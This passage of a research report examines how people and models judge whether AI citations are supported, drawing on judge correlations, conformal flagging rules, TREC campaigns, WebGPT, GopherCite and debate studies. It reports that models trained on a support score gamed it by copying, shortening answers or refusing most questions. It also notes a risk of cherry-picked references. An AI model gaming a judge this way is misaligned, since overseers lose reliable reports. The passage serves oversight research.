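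Even a perfect judge of support would reward copying, because copied sentences are more often supported. In one set of answers, human labelers found that 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with only 1.9% of the copied ones. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which answers became much shorter within a few training steps because a short answer has fewer chances to include an unsupported claim.

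Simple penalties caused other problems. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. They had more success when they compared individual sentences instead of whole answers and rewarded only sentences that the model had written itself, that added something to the question and that the passages supported. With another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the share of sentences that human annotators found unsupported fell from 33.2% to 24.8% after this training.

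These experiments used small models, and a larger one might find different shortcuts. But the support score rose sharply in the runs where the answers got worse, so a rising score isn't proof that a model's citations are improving.

### When automatic judges agree

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. So when several models accept the same citation, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

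Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much information is lost as a result. Their judges chose the better of two answers. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The errors of ten open models had an average correlation of 0.21, making the models equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

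Using weaker judges does not necessarily improve accuracy. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more varied panel of eleven, whose votes were worth those of 3.8 independent judges. But a second or third leading model adds less reassurance than an independent vote would. These figures come from choices between answers, so the correlation between judges could be higher or lower for citations.

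Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that even models that work in very different ways share errors. They compared language models with Jev, a classifier that outputs only probabilities. When Jev was confident but disagreed with the human label, the language models agreed with Jev 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed about 50.3% of the time. On all seven sets of graded criteria, the automatic judges agreed with one another more than with people.

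Some of those shared errors may be correct grades. The automatic judges usually graded lower than the people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. In that case, the models would have applied the instructions correctly and still been marked wrong. When a group of models disagrees with a human label, the label is worth rechecking, as Seo and colleagues found when they re-examined fact-checking benchmarks.

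Some evidence suggests that models' unanimous decisions about citations are likely to be correct. The human reviewer for Leung and colleagues confirmed the 870 decisions on which all six models had agreed. But the reviewer was checking the models' decisions rather than judging the pairs from scratch, which could have made agreement more likely.

Outside knowledge is one likely source of shared mistakes. Most large models were probably trained on text about the Masters and its green jackets, so three of them could accept the claim about Jack Nicklaus for the same reason. A fourth model trained on similar text would probably accept it too, without adding any evidence that the article supports the claim.

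## What can an overseer do when judges disagree?

An overseer can take a vote, bring in an expert, record every verdict, or send disputed citations to a person. The best choice depends on why the judges disagree. A calibrated cut-off can also limit the share of unsupported citations that are accepted, but the limit holds only for citations like the examples used to set the cut-off, and only by the standard of the people who labelled those examples.

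### What each option assumes

| Option | Works if | Goes wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Judges make separate, random mistakes | Most judges share a mistake or are too strict or too lenient |
| Expert adjudication | The claim has one right verdict that a careful reader can find | The sentence has two readings, or the expert follows a different rule |
| Keeping the spread of verdicts | Whoever uses the result can act on a split | Someone has to decide whether to publish the sentence |
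| Sending split cases to a person | Mistakes show up as disagreements | All the judges make the same mistake |
| Naming the judge and protocol with every rate | Readers want to compare rates | Readers want to know which citations are bad |

If one annotator in three misreads a name, a majority vote corrects the mistake. But two golf fans could outvote the one judge who noticed that the article about Jack Nicklaus mentions only green jackets. For the sentence about the Zhangzhou factory, the overseer should either keep both verdicts, with the reading behind each, or ask for the sentence to be rewritten.

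### Votes and panels

Even after choosing a panel, an overseer has to decide how many votes it takes to flag a citation. Three of the automatic judges that Goo and colleagues tested on 300 cited sentences flagged 13, 20 and 53 of them. The published overlaps between pairs of judges are enough to work out roughly what each voting rule would do:

| Flag a sentence if | Sentences flagged, out of 300 |
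|---|---|
| All three judges reject it | 1 to 5 |
| At least two reject it | 15 to 23 |
| At least one rejects it | 62 to 66 |

We can't tell from the votes which of these rules comes closest to the true number of unsupported citations. Goo and colleagues make the same objection to panels in general, arguing that averaging several judges' arbitrary cut-offs produces another arbitrary cut-off, and that only human labels can show whether it is in the right place.

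Some benchmarks use agreement to choose the panel of judges. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) selected GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.7 partly because their scores correlated strongly with the average of all the judges tested. The three were highly consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean identical scores). But judges chosen for being close to the average will tend to agree with each other. If most of the candidates shared a mistake, this method would count against a judge that avoided it.

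An overseer also has some reason not to let a model judge its own answers. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false statements in the sources that models wrote from, then had judges check the answers against the original sources. When an answer had avoided the planted falsehood, the writer's own model flagged it 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two judges did. The study found no robust evidence that judges generally missed the planted errors in their own model's answers. The gap could therefore mean that judges are lenient towards their own model, or that they raise fewer false alarms about writing like their own.

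### Sending split cases to a person

If the overseer sent every split verdict to a human reviewer, the reviewer would have to read 61 of those 300 sentences, about one in five. That reviewer would miss any sentence that all three judges had wrongly accepted. Checking a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well would give some idea of how many such mistakes remain.

Ding and colleagues used a sensitive version of this approach to check the human labels in VeriGray. They ran five models on the sentences that annotators had not already marked as out-dependent or ambiguous. If even one model disagreed with the human label, the annotators reviewed it. As Ding and colleagues point out, this kind of check can't distinguish a wrong label from an ambiguous sentence, so a person still has to.

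An overseer with only one automatic judge can use its grades to decide which sentences people should review. VeriGray's "explicitly supported" label was designed partly for this, so that an overseer can accept close paraphrases automatically and leave harder sentences to human experts. Ding and colleagues accepted only the sentences that the best detector, GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages, labeled explicitly supported. This covered over 60% of sentences, with an error rate below 4%. For 1,000 sentences, that would mean about two dozen wrongly accepted and about 400 left for people to read.

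This is a useful reduction in work, since about 15% of all sentences in VeriGray were unfaithful. But the web pages were ones the annotators had saved while labelling the data, and an overseer would not usually have such a well-chosen collection. The same detector did less well at sorting all the clear cases into faithful and unfaithful. It found 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and 75% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. DeepSeek-V3 found only 21%, although 90% of its flags were right.

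The detectors rarely identified the sentences most likely to divide people, and every prompted model missed most of the out-dependent and ambiguous ones. Giving GPT-5 the web pages made its "out-dependent" labels more accurate but did not help it find more out-dependent sentences. The models usually mislabelled these sentences as supported, so a claim like the one about Nicklaus could easily pass without review. The 4% error rate seems to count only fabricated and contradicting sentences, in which case it would not include that claim.

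### A flagging rule with a guarantee

None of these methods tells an overseer how many bad citations will get through. Goo and colleagues propose a rule that does, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. It needs an automatic judge that outputs a probability of support, which serves as the citation's score. The steps are:

1. Collect *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported. Suppose *n* is 99.
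2. Score them with the automatic judge and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of unsupported citations that the overseer is willing to miss. Suppose α is 0.10.
4. Calculate *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up to a whole number". Here *k* is 100 × 0.90, or 90.
5. Set the cut-off at the 90th score in the sorted list.
6. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the cut-off.

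If the 90th score is 0.42, the rule flags a new citation that scores 0.30 but not one that scores 0.60. On average, it will flag at least 90% of unsupported citations.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability: a new unsupported citation must be the same kind of thing as the 99 old ones, so that its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100. In 90 of those 100 ranks, its score is no higher than the 90th-lowest old score, so the rule flags it. Ties can only raise the chance of a flag, because the rule also flags scores equal to the cut-off.

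The argument holds even if the judge is inaccurate. If a judge gave every citation a random score between 0 and 1, the cut-off would be about 0.9, and the rule would catch about 90% of the unsupported citations but also flag about 90% of the supported ones. A better judge lets the overseer catch the same share of unsupported citations with fewer false alarms.

Adding 1 to *n* matters when there are few labels. With 25 calibration citations and a 90% target, the rule uses the 24th score. In repeated tests it caught 92% of unsupported citations, while a cut-off at the ordinary 90th percentile caught 85%. With 200 calibration citations, the difference almost disappeared.

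The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets. With a calibration set of 99 citations, the true catch rate of any one cut-off will usually be between about 84% and 95%. The 90% is also a share of the unsupported citations, not of the accepted ones. If 100 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, about 10 of them will get through. The guarantee does not limit how many of the 900 supported citations a person will have to review.

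Goo and colleagues flag citations instead of deleting them. Their system first looks for another retrieved passage that supports the claim and, if the judge accepts one, moves the citation there. In tests, a simple keyword search ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. But in real answers, most claims that deserved a flag had no support in any retrieved passage, so a person still had to deal with them.

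### When new citations are harder than the old ones

Goo and colleagues calibrated the rule on QASA, a set of questions about research papers. They created unsupported citations by pairing answers with other passages from the same paper. On pairs held back for testing, the rule caught 90%, 94% and 98% of these citations, matching the targets. At the 90% setting, it flagged only about 3% of citations in answers produced with OpenScholar's prompts and 6% of those produced with PaperQA2's.

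Those calibration pairs were easy, with an average score of 0.20 from the judge, because the passages often had little to do with the answer. Bad citations in practice are often on topic, so Goo and colleagues also tested the cut-off on 71 SciFact pairs that people had labelled unsupported. These passages were about the right subject but contradicted the claim, and their average score was 0.50.

| Target catch rate | Caught on easy pairs | Caught on harder pairs |
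|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 98% | 61% |

The rule's arithmetic was still correct, but the new citations were not exchangeable with the old ones. Goo and colleagues had to raise the cut-off from 0.42 to 0.83 to catch 90% of the harder pairs. At the higher cut-off, the rule would flag about 46% of all citations in the research assistants' answers, so an overseer with 1,000 citations would have to review about 460, compared with 30 to 60 at the original cut-off. Goo and colleagues regard the SciFact pairs as close to the worst case and expect real citations to fall between the two sets. Even so, anyone who quotes the low review figures together with the 90% catch rate should say that both come from the easy calibration.

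They recommend recalibrating on citations from the system that the overseer actually uses. If 5% of those citations are unsupported, this could mean checking about 2,000 to find 99 unsupported ones for the calibration set. Goo and colleagues suggest labelling at least 200 *flagged* citations, which would be less work because more of them are unsupported. But every citation flagged under the old cut-off has a score at or below it, so a new cut-off based only on those scores could never be higher. An overseer who suspects that the cut-off is too low needs to sample from all the citations, including those that passed.

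The overseer may also need to recalibrate after the system changes. If developers train a model to satisfy the judge, the unsupported citations that remain will tend to be ones the judge scores highly. Goo and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### A guarantee is relative to the labels

The rule's guarantee covers citations that the calibration annotators would call unsupported. If people disagree about those labels, the guarantee can't be used to decide who is right. If the annotators accepted claims that overstated their sources, the calibration set would contain no such claims, and an overseer would have no guarantee of catching them. If the annotators were too strict, the set would include some sound citations with high scores, which would raise the cut-off and send more citations to review.

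Using the majority verdict as the label can hide disagreement among judges. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) studied a method that lists possible skin conditions for each patient and is meant to include the right one a chosen share of the time. Dermatologists often disagreed about which condition was right. The researchers calibrated the method on one combined label per patient, with a target of 72%, but it fell short by 10% on average when tested against the dermatologists' actual range of opinions.

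Stutz and colleagues solved this by drawing labels at random, in proportion to the experts' opinions, and calibrating on many such draws. For citations, a pair that two of five annotators rejected would enter the unsupported set in about two-fifths of the draws, rather than never, as under a majority vote, so disputed citations would influence the cut-off. The guarantee would still be relative to those five annotators, but Stutz and colleagues say this is the best one can hope for when nobody can observe the true label.

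*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) also notes that a guarantee based on noisy labels formally covers only those labels, and that noise tends to make such methods more cautious in practice. That may be true of random mistakes, but the dermatology results show that a vote can make them less cautious, because it removes the variation that would have led to caution.

### Naming the judge and the protocol

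Goo and colleagues want anyone who publishes a rate of unsupported citations to name the judge and the protocol, because the same answers can appear to have a rate of 3% or 18% depending on the judge. The protocol matters because even the same model can give different results with a different prompt. When they ran AttrScore-3B on 802 SciFact pairs, it accepted 94% of the supported claims and rejected 48% of the unsupported ones with one prompt, but accepted 87% and rejected 72% with another. They also warn that showing a judge only the beginning of each passage can raise the apparent rate of unsupported citations several times over.

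Whether a sentence counts as supported also depends on the rule for combining its citations. RAGTIME, a TREC track on writing reports from news articles in several languages, counts a sentence as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it. The sentence about the two benefits of cycling would fail under that rule, although it passed under the rule in Liu and colleagues' audit.

### How evaluation campaigns handle disagreement

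The organisers of TREC's main track on retrieval-augmented generation now publish two sets of support scores. For 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues listed scores from NIST's human judges in one table and those from GPT-OSS 120B in another, without merging them. They used a panel of models to judge whether retrieved passages were relevant, but a single model to judge support.

RAGTIME's organisers needed 25,032 human judgements of support but got only 17,071 because of an accident in assigning the work. They used GPT-5 mini to fill in the other 7,961 (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). On a test sample of 1,000, the model's precision and recall were both about 81%, which Lawrie and colleagues say was similar to the agreement when the coordinators checked a small sample of the human judgements.

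They then calculated the scores twice more, first counting every missing verdict as "supported" and then counting every one as "not supported". Kendall's tau with the published ranking on support was 0.91 when missing verdicts counted as "not supported", but only 0.48 when they counted as "supported". GPT-5 mini had evidently been strict, and the ranking depended heavily on that. An overseer can apply the same test to disputed verdicts. If a decision would be the same whether all of them count as supported or none do, the overseer doesn't need to resolve them.

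The track also had a fully automatic judge, based on a Llama 3 model, which was much more lenient. It rated 96% of one system's sentences as supported, compared with 56% in the mainly human evaluation. Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. The automatic scores support that conclusion better than the mainly human ones, in which no system scored above 64%. Part of the gap may be due to GPT-5 mini, a strict judge that supplied nearly a third of the verdicts in the mainly human evaluation.

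TREC's *Call for Participation* lists AutoJudge, which compares automatic judges, among the new tracks for 2026. Research groups submit judges, which score answers collected by other tracks. The answers are new and have no human verdicts yet, so a model can't have memorised them. The organisers later rank the judges by how well their scores match the human verdicts.

TREC Auto-Judge released its test data, with answers from two host tracks, on 26 August 2026 and extended the deadline to 14 October. The human assessments were due only after the TREC conference in mid-November. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues wrote in their proposal, *TREC Auto-Judge*, that the organisers would measure agreement on individual answers with kappa and alpha. The organisers would also compare rankings of whole systems, but these comparisons can hide errors on single citations.

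The pilot provides little evidence on how well judges of citation support match people. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) tested one such judge, but against RAGTIME's automatic judge instead of human verdicts. Although the two judges used the same prompt and closely related Llama models, tau between their rankings was only about 0.46. Farzi and colleagues attribute this to differences in model version and in how verdicts were combined, which is another reason to report the full protocol.

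Dietz and colleagues want automatic judges to work alongside human assessors in later years and to predict when it is safe to reuse earlier human verdicts. They acknowledge that it will be hard to give assessors helpful context without biasing them to agree. The same problem affects the TREC topics on which people saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own.

TREC's organisers have not yet accepted automatic judges as a standard method. In their call for 2027 track proposals, they describe automatic assessment as a research topic, though a necessary one for studying generated text (TREC, 2026). Anyone who proposes to use it must explain how they will validate it, and a correlation with past TREC rankings is not enough.

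## Does judging support bring back the judgement that sources were meant to remove?

Judging support brings back some of the judgement that sources were meant to remove. Someone who checks a claim against a passage doesn't have to research whether the claim is true, which is the part that takes the most work. But they still have to decide how to read both texts, what they may add from their own knowledge and how much support is enough. A support verdict also leaves out other questions that matter to an overseer, such as whether the system chose its sources fairly.

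### What the developers hoped for

WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, searched the web, collected extracts from pages and wrote answers that cited them. Paid labellers compared pairs of answers, and the model learned from their preferences. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) call the references crucial because labellers would otherwise have had to research each answer independently, a "difficult and subjective" process.

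They argue that it is hard to establish whether any given claim is true, since claims can be technical, subjective or vague, but "much easier" to judge how well a set of sources supports it. They also think it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support, and that such a procedure improves agreement between labellers.

These claims are about what is easier. Nakano and colleagues never say that references remove judgement altogether, and their own procedure required plenty of it. Labellers rated how trustworthy each source was, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and then weighed everything up. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, so labellers had to decide which references were reliable and whether a claim was common knowledge.

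Labellers took about ten minutes on average to compare answers, and two labellers agreed 73% of the time on which answer was better overall. This figure doesn't show whether references improved agreement, because all the answers had references and the labellers were also weighing usefulness and coherence.

DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), separated the tasks more clearly. Software ensured that each quotation matched its source word for word, and human raters decided whether the quotation supported the answer. The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations.

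Rashkin and colleagues gave AIS a narrower aim, deliberately avoiding "absolute judgments" about whether a statement is factual. But under their guidelines, annotators must reject a response that is misleadingly worded or leaves out important context, so they have to judge which context is important. Rashkin and colleagues also suggest that future users of AIS might separate unanimous verdicts from cases with some inherent ambiguity.

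### What the developers worried about

Nakano and colleagues warn that references are "far from a panacea". Their training rewarded the model for choosing references that labellers would find convincing, even if those references misrepresented the evidence as a whole. They expected this problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" reports early signs that WebGPT accepted the assumptions behind a question. A small test with 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions gave suggestive evidence that it answered less accurately when the question took the false belief for granted. The paper also raises the concern that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely on them too much.

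Menick and colleagues list similar problems: unreliable pages, cherry-picked quotations and contested opinions stated as fact. They add that some true claims have no short quotation to support them. To support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, a system would have to list every president's occupations.

Both teams therefore knew that a supported answer could mislead. They said less about whether the support verdict itself depends on the reader.

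### The argument that judgement returns

The argument has three premises:

1. A passage supports a claim if a reader would accept the claim on the strength of the passage.
2. Whether a reader accepts it depends partly on what the reader already knows and how strict they are.
3. No written rule completely settles how much a reader may add or how strict to be.

If all three are true, a support verdict depends partly on a judgement that neither the texts nor the instructions determine.

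The first premise describes how researchers usually define support. AIS defines it by what a generic hearer would agree to, and GopherCite's raters had to say whether the evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. For VeriGray, Ding and colleagues instead defined support as logical implication. But a judge using that definition would still have to decide what the sentences mean before working out what they imply, as would someone translating them into formal logic.

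GopherCite's instructions illustrate the second premise. Raters had to reject an answer "if you happen to know the answer is false". According to the misprinted paragraph, George Harrison was 20 when his first solo album came out. A Beatles fan who knew his real birth year would have to reject that claim. Someone who had never heard of him could accept it, and both would be following the instructions correctly. Under AIS, both should accept it, whatever they know.

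The third premise is easier to dispute, since rules settle many cases, such as whether to accept a surname alone or a rounded number. But rules contain words such as "common knowledge" and "important context", which someone has to apply to each new case. Besides using written rules, Menick and colleagues compared raters' preferences between answers with their own, and kept the raters who agreed with them at least 85% of the time.

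In Lewis Carroll's short dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but won't conclude that the two sides are equal. Achilles persuades him to accept a rule that if both statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise still won't draw the conclusion, and asks for a further rule that covers all three statements. Achilles could add rules forever, because accepting a rule is different from using it to draw a conclusion. Similarly, an annotator who has memorised the guidelines still has to work out how they apply to a particular passage and claim. The dialogue shows that rules can't replace inference, but it doesn't show that readers will infer different things, since hardly any real reader would hesitate over the triangle.

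The argument also shows only that some judgement remains, not how much or whether it is the judgement that developers wanted to avoid.

### The reply

A defender of source grounding can accept all three premises. Developers mainly wanted to spare people independent research, and support judges don't have to do any. The remaining judgement is smaller and concerns only two texts, so anyone can check it by reading them, and most people agree in clear cases.

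Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, provide some theory behind this reply. They argue that an AI's explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In one of their examples, a person has to decide whether a maze has a route to the exit. Finding a route may take a long time, but if the AI draws one, the person can quickly check that it doesn't cross any walls.

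A quotation from a trusted source can do the same for a simple factual question. If an encyclopedia states that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a reader needs only that sentence to check the answer. Highlighting a few words in a film review is much less useful for checking whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may have praised the special effects but hated the film.

Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier experiments. By their classification, explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. None of the other 24 gave clear evidence that explanations had this effect. Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results had been published, so the table illustrates their theory but is a weak test of it.

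The maze example also shows the limits of the reply. If the AI draws a route through a wall, the maze may still have a real exit, just as a claim may be true even if the cited passage doesn't support it. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one is not enough, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each. Likewise, a passage that praises one treatment can't show that the treatment is the best available without evidence about the others.

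Automatic judges agree much less about which citations to flag than about which to accept, so the argument that judges agree in clear cases is weakest for bad citations.

One way to handle the remaining judgement is to measure it as a source of error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a person who checks an AI's answer over several rounds and may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Anyone applying the model must supply both rates.

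Suppose each rate is at most 10%. A false claim would then pass one check at most 20% of the time, and three independent checks at most 0.8% of the time. But the checks might not be independent, because a reader who misunderstands a word in the first round will probably misunderstand it in the next two. The calculation is useful only if someone has measured how often people make such mistakes and whether they repeat them.

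### An easy claim and a hard one

When asked about Bayes' theorem, GopherCite answered that the theorem is a mathematical formula for determining conditional probability, and quoted a page that says this in almost the same words. Raters marked the answer as supported. They had to use some judgement, if only to recognise that the quotation's extra words about who Thomas Bayes was made no difference. But it is hard to imagine a competent reader rejecting the claim, so the need for judgement has no practical importance here.

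It isn't always obvious which claims are easy to judge. Another answer was that the ancestors of the domestic goat originated in western Asia. It counted as supported because the quotation said that goats were "adapted from the wild bezoar ibex" there. A strict reader could object that the quotation describes where people domesticated goats, not where the wild ibex first came from, which makes the case less clear.

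In a much harder case, GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you. It answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". The answer was rated plausible and supported but not true.

Under GopherCite's instructions, raters who knew that the drink doesn't make people grow wings should have rejected the answer. The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true. A clear rule and knowledge of the relevant fact were therefore not enough to make them reject the answer.

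Menick and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the task itself. If no page in the search results denies that Red Bull causes wings to grow, the model has nothing to quote in support of a true answer. The best available answer may then be a false one with a loosely relevant quotation, and raters can find a reason to accept it.

A defender of the reply would point out that the dispute is narrow. The judges don't need to research energy drinks to understand it. They can point to the word "slogan" and see that they disagree over whether a page that reports a slogan also endorses it. Zaenen and colleagues' rule, which distinguishes what authors assert from what they report, would settle the disagreement.

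A rule that settles one case may not settle the next. When GopherCite was asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The page does say that a fireman burns houses, but it is describing a fictional world. An overseer could add a rule about fiction, and later perhaps one about satire. Each rule would prevent some disputes, but someone would still have to judge whether a passage was fictional or satirical.

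### What a support verdict leaves out

Even if every judge agreed that a passage supports a claim, an overseer would not know the answers to three questions:

- Is the source right?
- Did the system choose its sources fairly?
- Do the supported sentences add up to a fair account?

GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, show that an answer can be supported without being true. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations but with lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.4% truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers must therefore have been plausible and supported but not truthful. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary questions.

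In a related check, Goo and colleagues ran the automatic judge they had chosen for citations on 843 items from PubMedQA, where the labels record whether a study's conclusion was yes or no. The kappa between the judge's verdicts and those labels was 0.02, so they agreed about as often as expected by chance. Goo and colleagues call this the intended result, because the judge is meant to check support, not whether a conclusion is correct.

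The result is a good reason not to use support verdicts to measure correctness. It is weaker evidence that the judge measured support well, because a judge that accepted almost everything, or couldn't follow medical abstracts, would also have a kappa near zero.

Reading a passage more carefully doesn't reveal whether the system chose it fairly. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that seems convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. The reader would have to look for the other studies, which is the kind of research that citations were supposed to make unnecessary.

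A fair choice of sources can still lead to an unfair answer. Suppose an answer about a drug has four sentences about its benefits, each fully supported by a clinical trial report, but doesn't mention the serious side effects described in the same reports. Every citation would pass. Goo and colleagues leave this problem to future work, which they say should test whether all the cited evidence together justifies a claim and account for contradictions and selective citation.

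Overseers usually want to know whether to believe an answer. A support verdict doesn't settle that, though a defender of source grounding could fairly reply that it was never meant to.

### Do passages and quotations help people judge?

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested 80 online workers on claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half the claims were true and half false. Some workers saw only the claim, while others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation from ChatGPT, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

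Workers who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Accuracy was 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the single explanation, which took about one minute per claim to read instead of two and a half. The table shows accuracy when that explanation was right and when it was wrong.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
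| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The workers tended to believe the explanation even when it was wrong. Those who read the paragraphs were not misled, but they judged only 54% of the same claims correctly, little better than guessing. Si and colleagues suggest that these claims may have been harder. Missing evidence was also a problem, because the ten paragraphs contained all the evidence needed for only 81.5% of the claims.

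The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which was right 78% of the time. Current models would make fewer mistakes, but the study doesn't show whether people would catch the remaining ones.

The workers were judging whether claims were true, and some of their errors suggest that judging support would have been easier. One worker looked for evidence that the Bee Gees had gone on tour eleven times, found only a couple of tours in the paragraphs, and still judged the claim true, when it was false. The same worker could have answered "no" without guessing if asked whether the paragraphs supported the claim.

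Quotations also helped in an earlier experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, usually a science fiction story of about 5,000 words. One group had only the passage, a second also had short quotations that writers had selected to support each answer, and a third had the quotations and the writers' arguments.

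Workers' accuracy was 63% to 70% with the passage alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. It rose to 72% to 74% with quotations, but was 68% to 72% when workers also saw the arguments. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

This is moderately good evidence for the reply, since people did better with quotations and gained nothing from being told how to interpret them. But they saw quotations for both answers, whereas a person checking an AI's citations usually sees only what the system selected to support its own answer.

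The number of quotations also seemed to sway people. When workers had quotations but no arguments, they chose an answer 2.8 percentage points more often for each additional quotation supporting it. When they had arguments as well, the increase was 4.2 points. Writers may have found more quotations for answers that were easier to defend, so the number of quotations may not explain the whole increase. If it explains some of it, a system could make a weak answer more persuasive by adding quotations.

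### Does it help to hear the other side?

The WebGPT and GopherCite teams both suggested debate as a remedy for cherry-picked evidence. In a debate, two people or models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, and each can point out what the other has left out.

Early results were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments to their earlier experiment, but people still answered about as well without any arguments.

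A later experiment was more successful. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, relying on arguments and quotations from people who had read it. They were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy, in which one person argues for a single answer that may be wrong. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant hid relevant evidence, which is close to what the developers feared from cherry-picked citations.

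When models did the arguing, judges' accuracy did not clearly differ between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). Relative to the length of their arguments, the models used less than half as many quotations as people did. In their debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. Those models are three years old, and newer ones may well choose evidence better.

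Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. They take this as a sign that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than checking it better. If so, debate might help an overseer more to find sources that a system left out than to decide whether a cited passage supports a claim.

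Their own experiments used models as judges of code and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of models, a critic model improved the verdicts and reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique provided most of the benefit. But the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. If the same holds for citations, a critic who objects that a passage never mentions a date will help only if the judge rereads the passage to check.

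People's existing beliefs could also affect their verdicts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges with strong views about COVID-19. After a debate between models, people judged claims correctly 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for model judges imitating people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a result more favourable to people. It also found that judges who were highly confident after a debate were more likely to be right. The two studies don't show whether people or models are generally better judges, but both suggest that judges' starting beliefs need monitoring.

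*Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that it is hard to give useful help to people who know that an AI is usually right. Anyone who checks citations from a good system is in that position. An overseer could test how alert judges are by planting some bad citations. Parrish and colleagues included similar checks in their 90-second task, for example by attaching quotations about a different question to the wrong answer. The typical worker still got about one in nine of them wrong.
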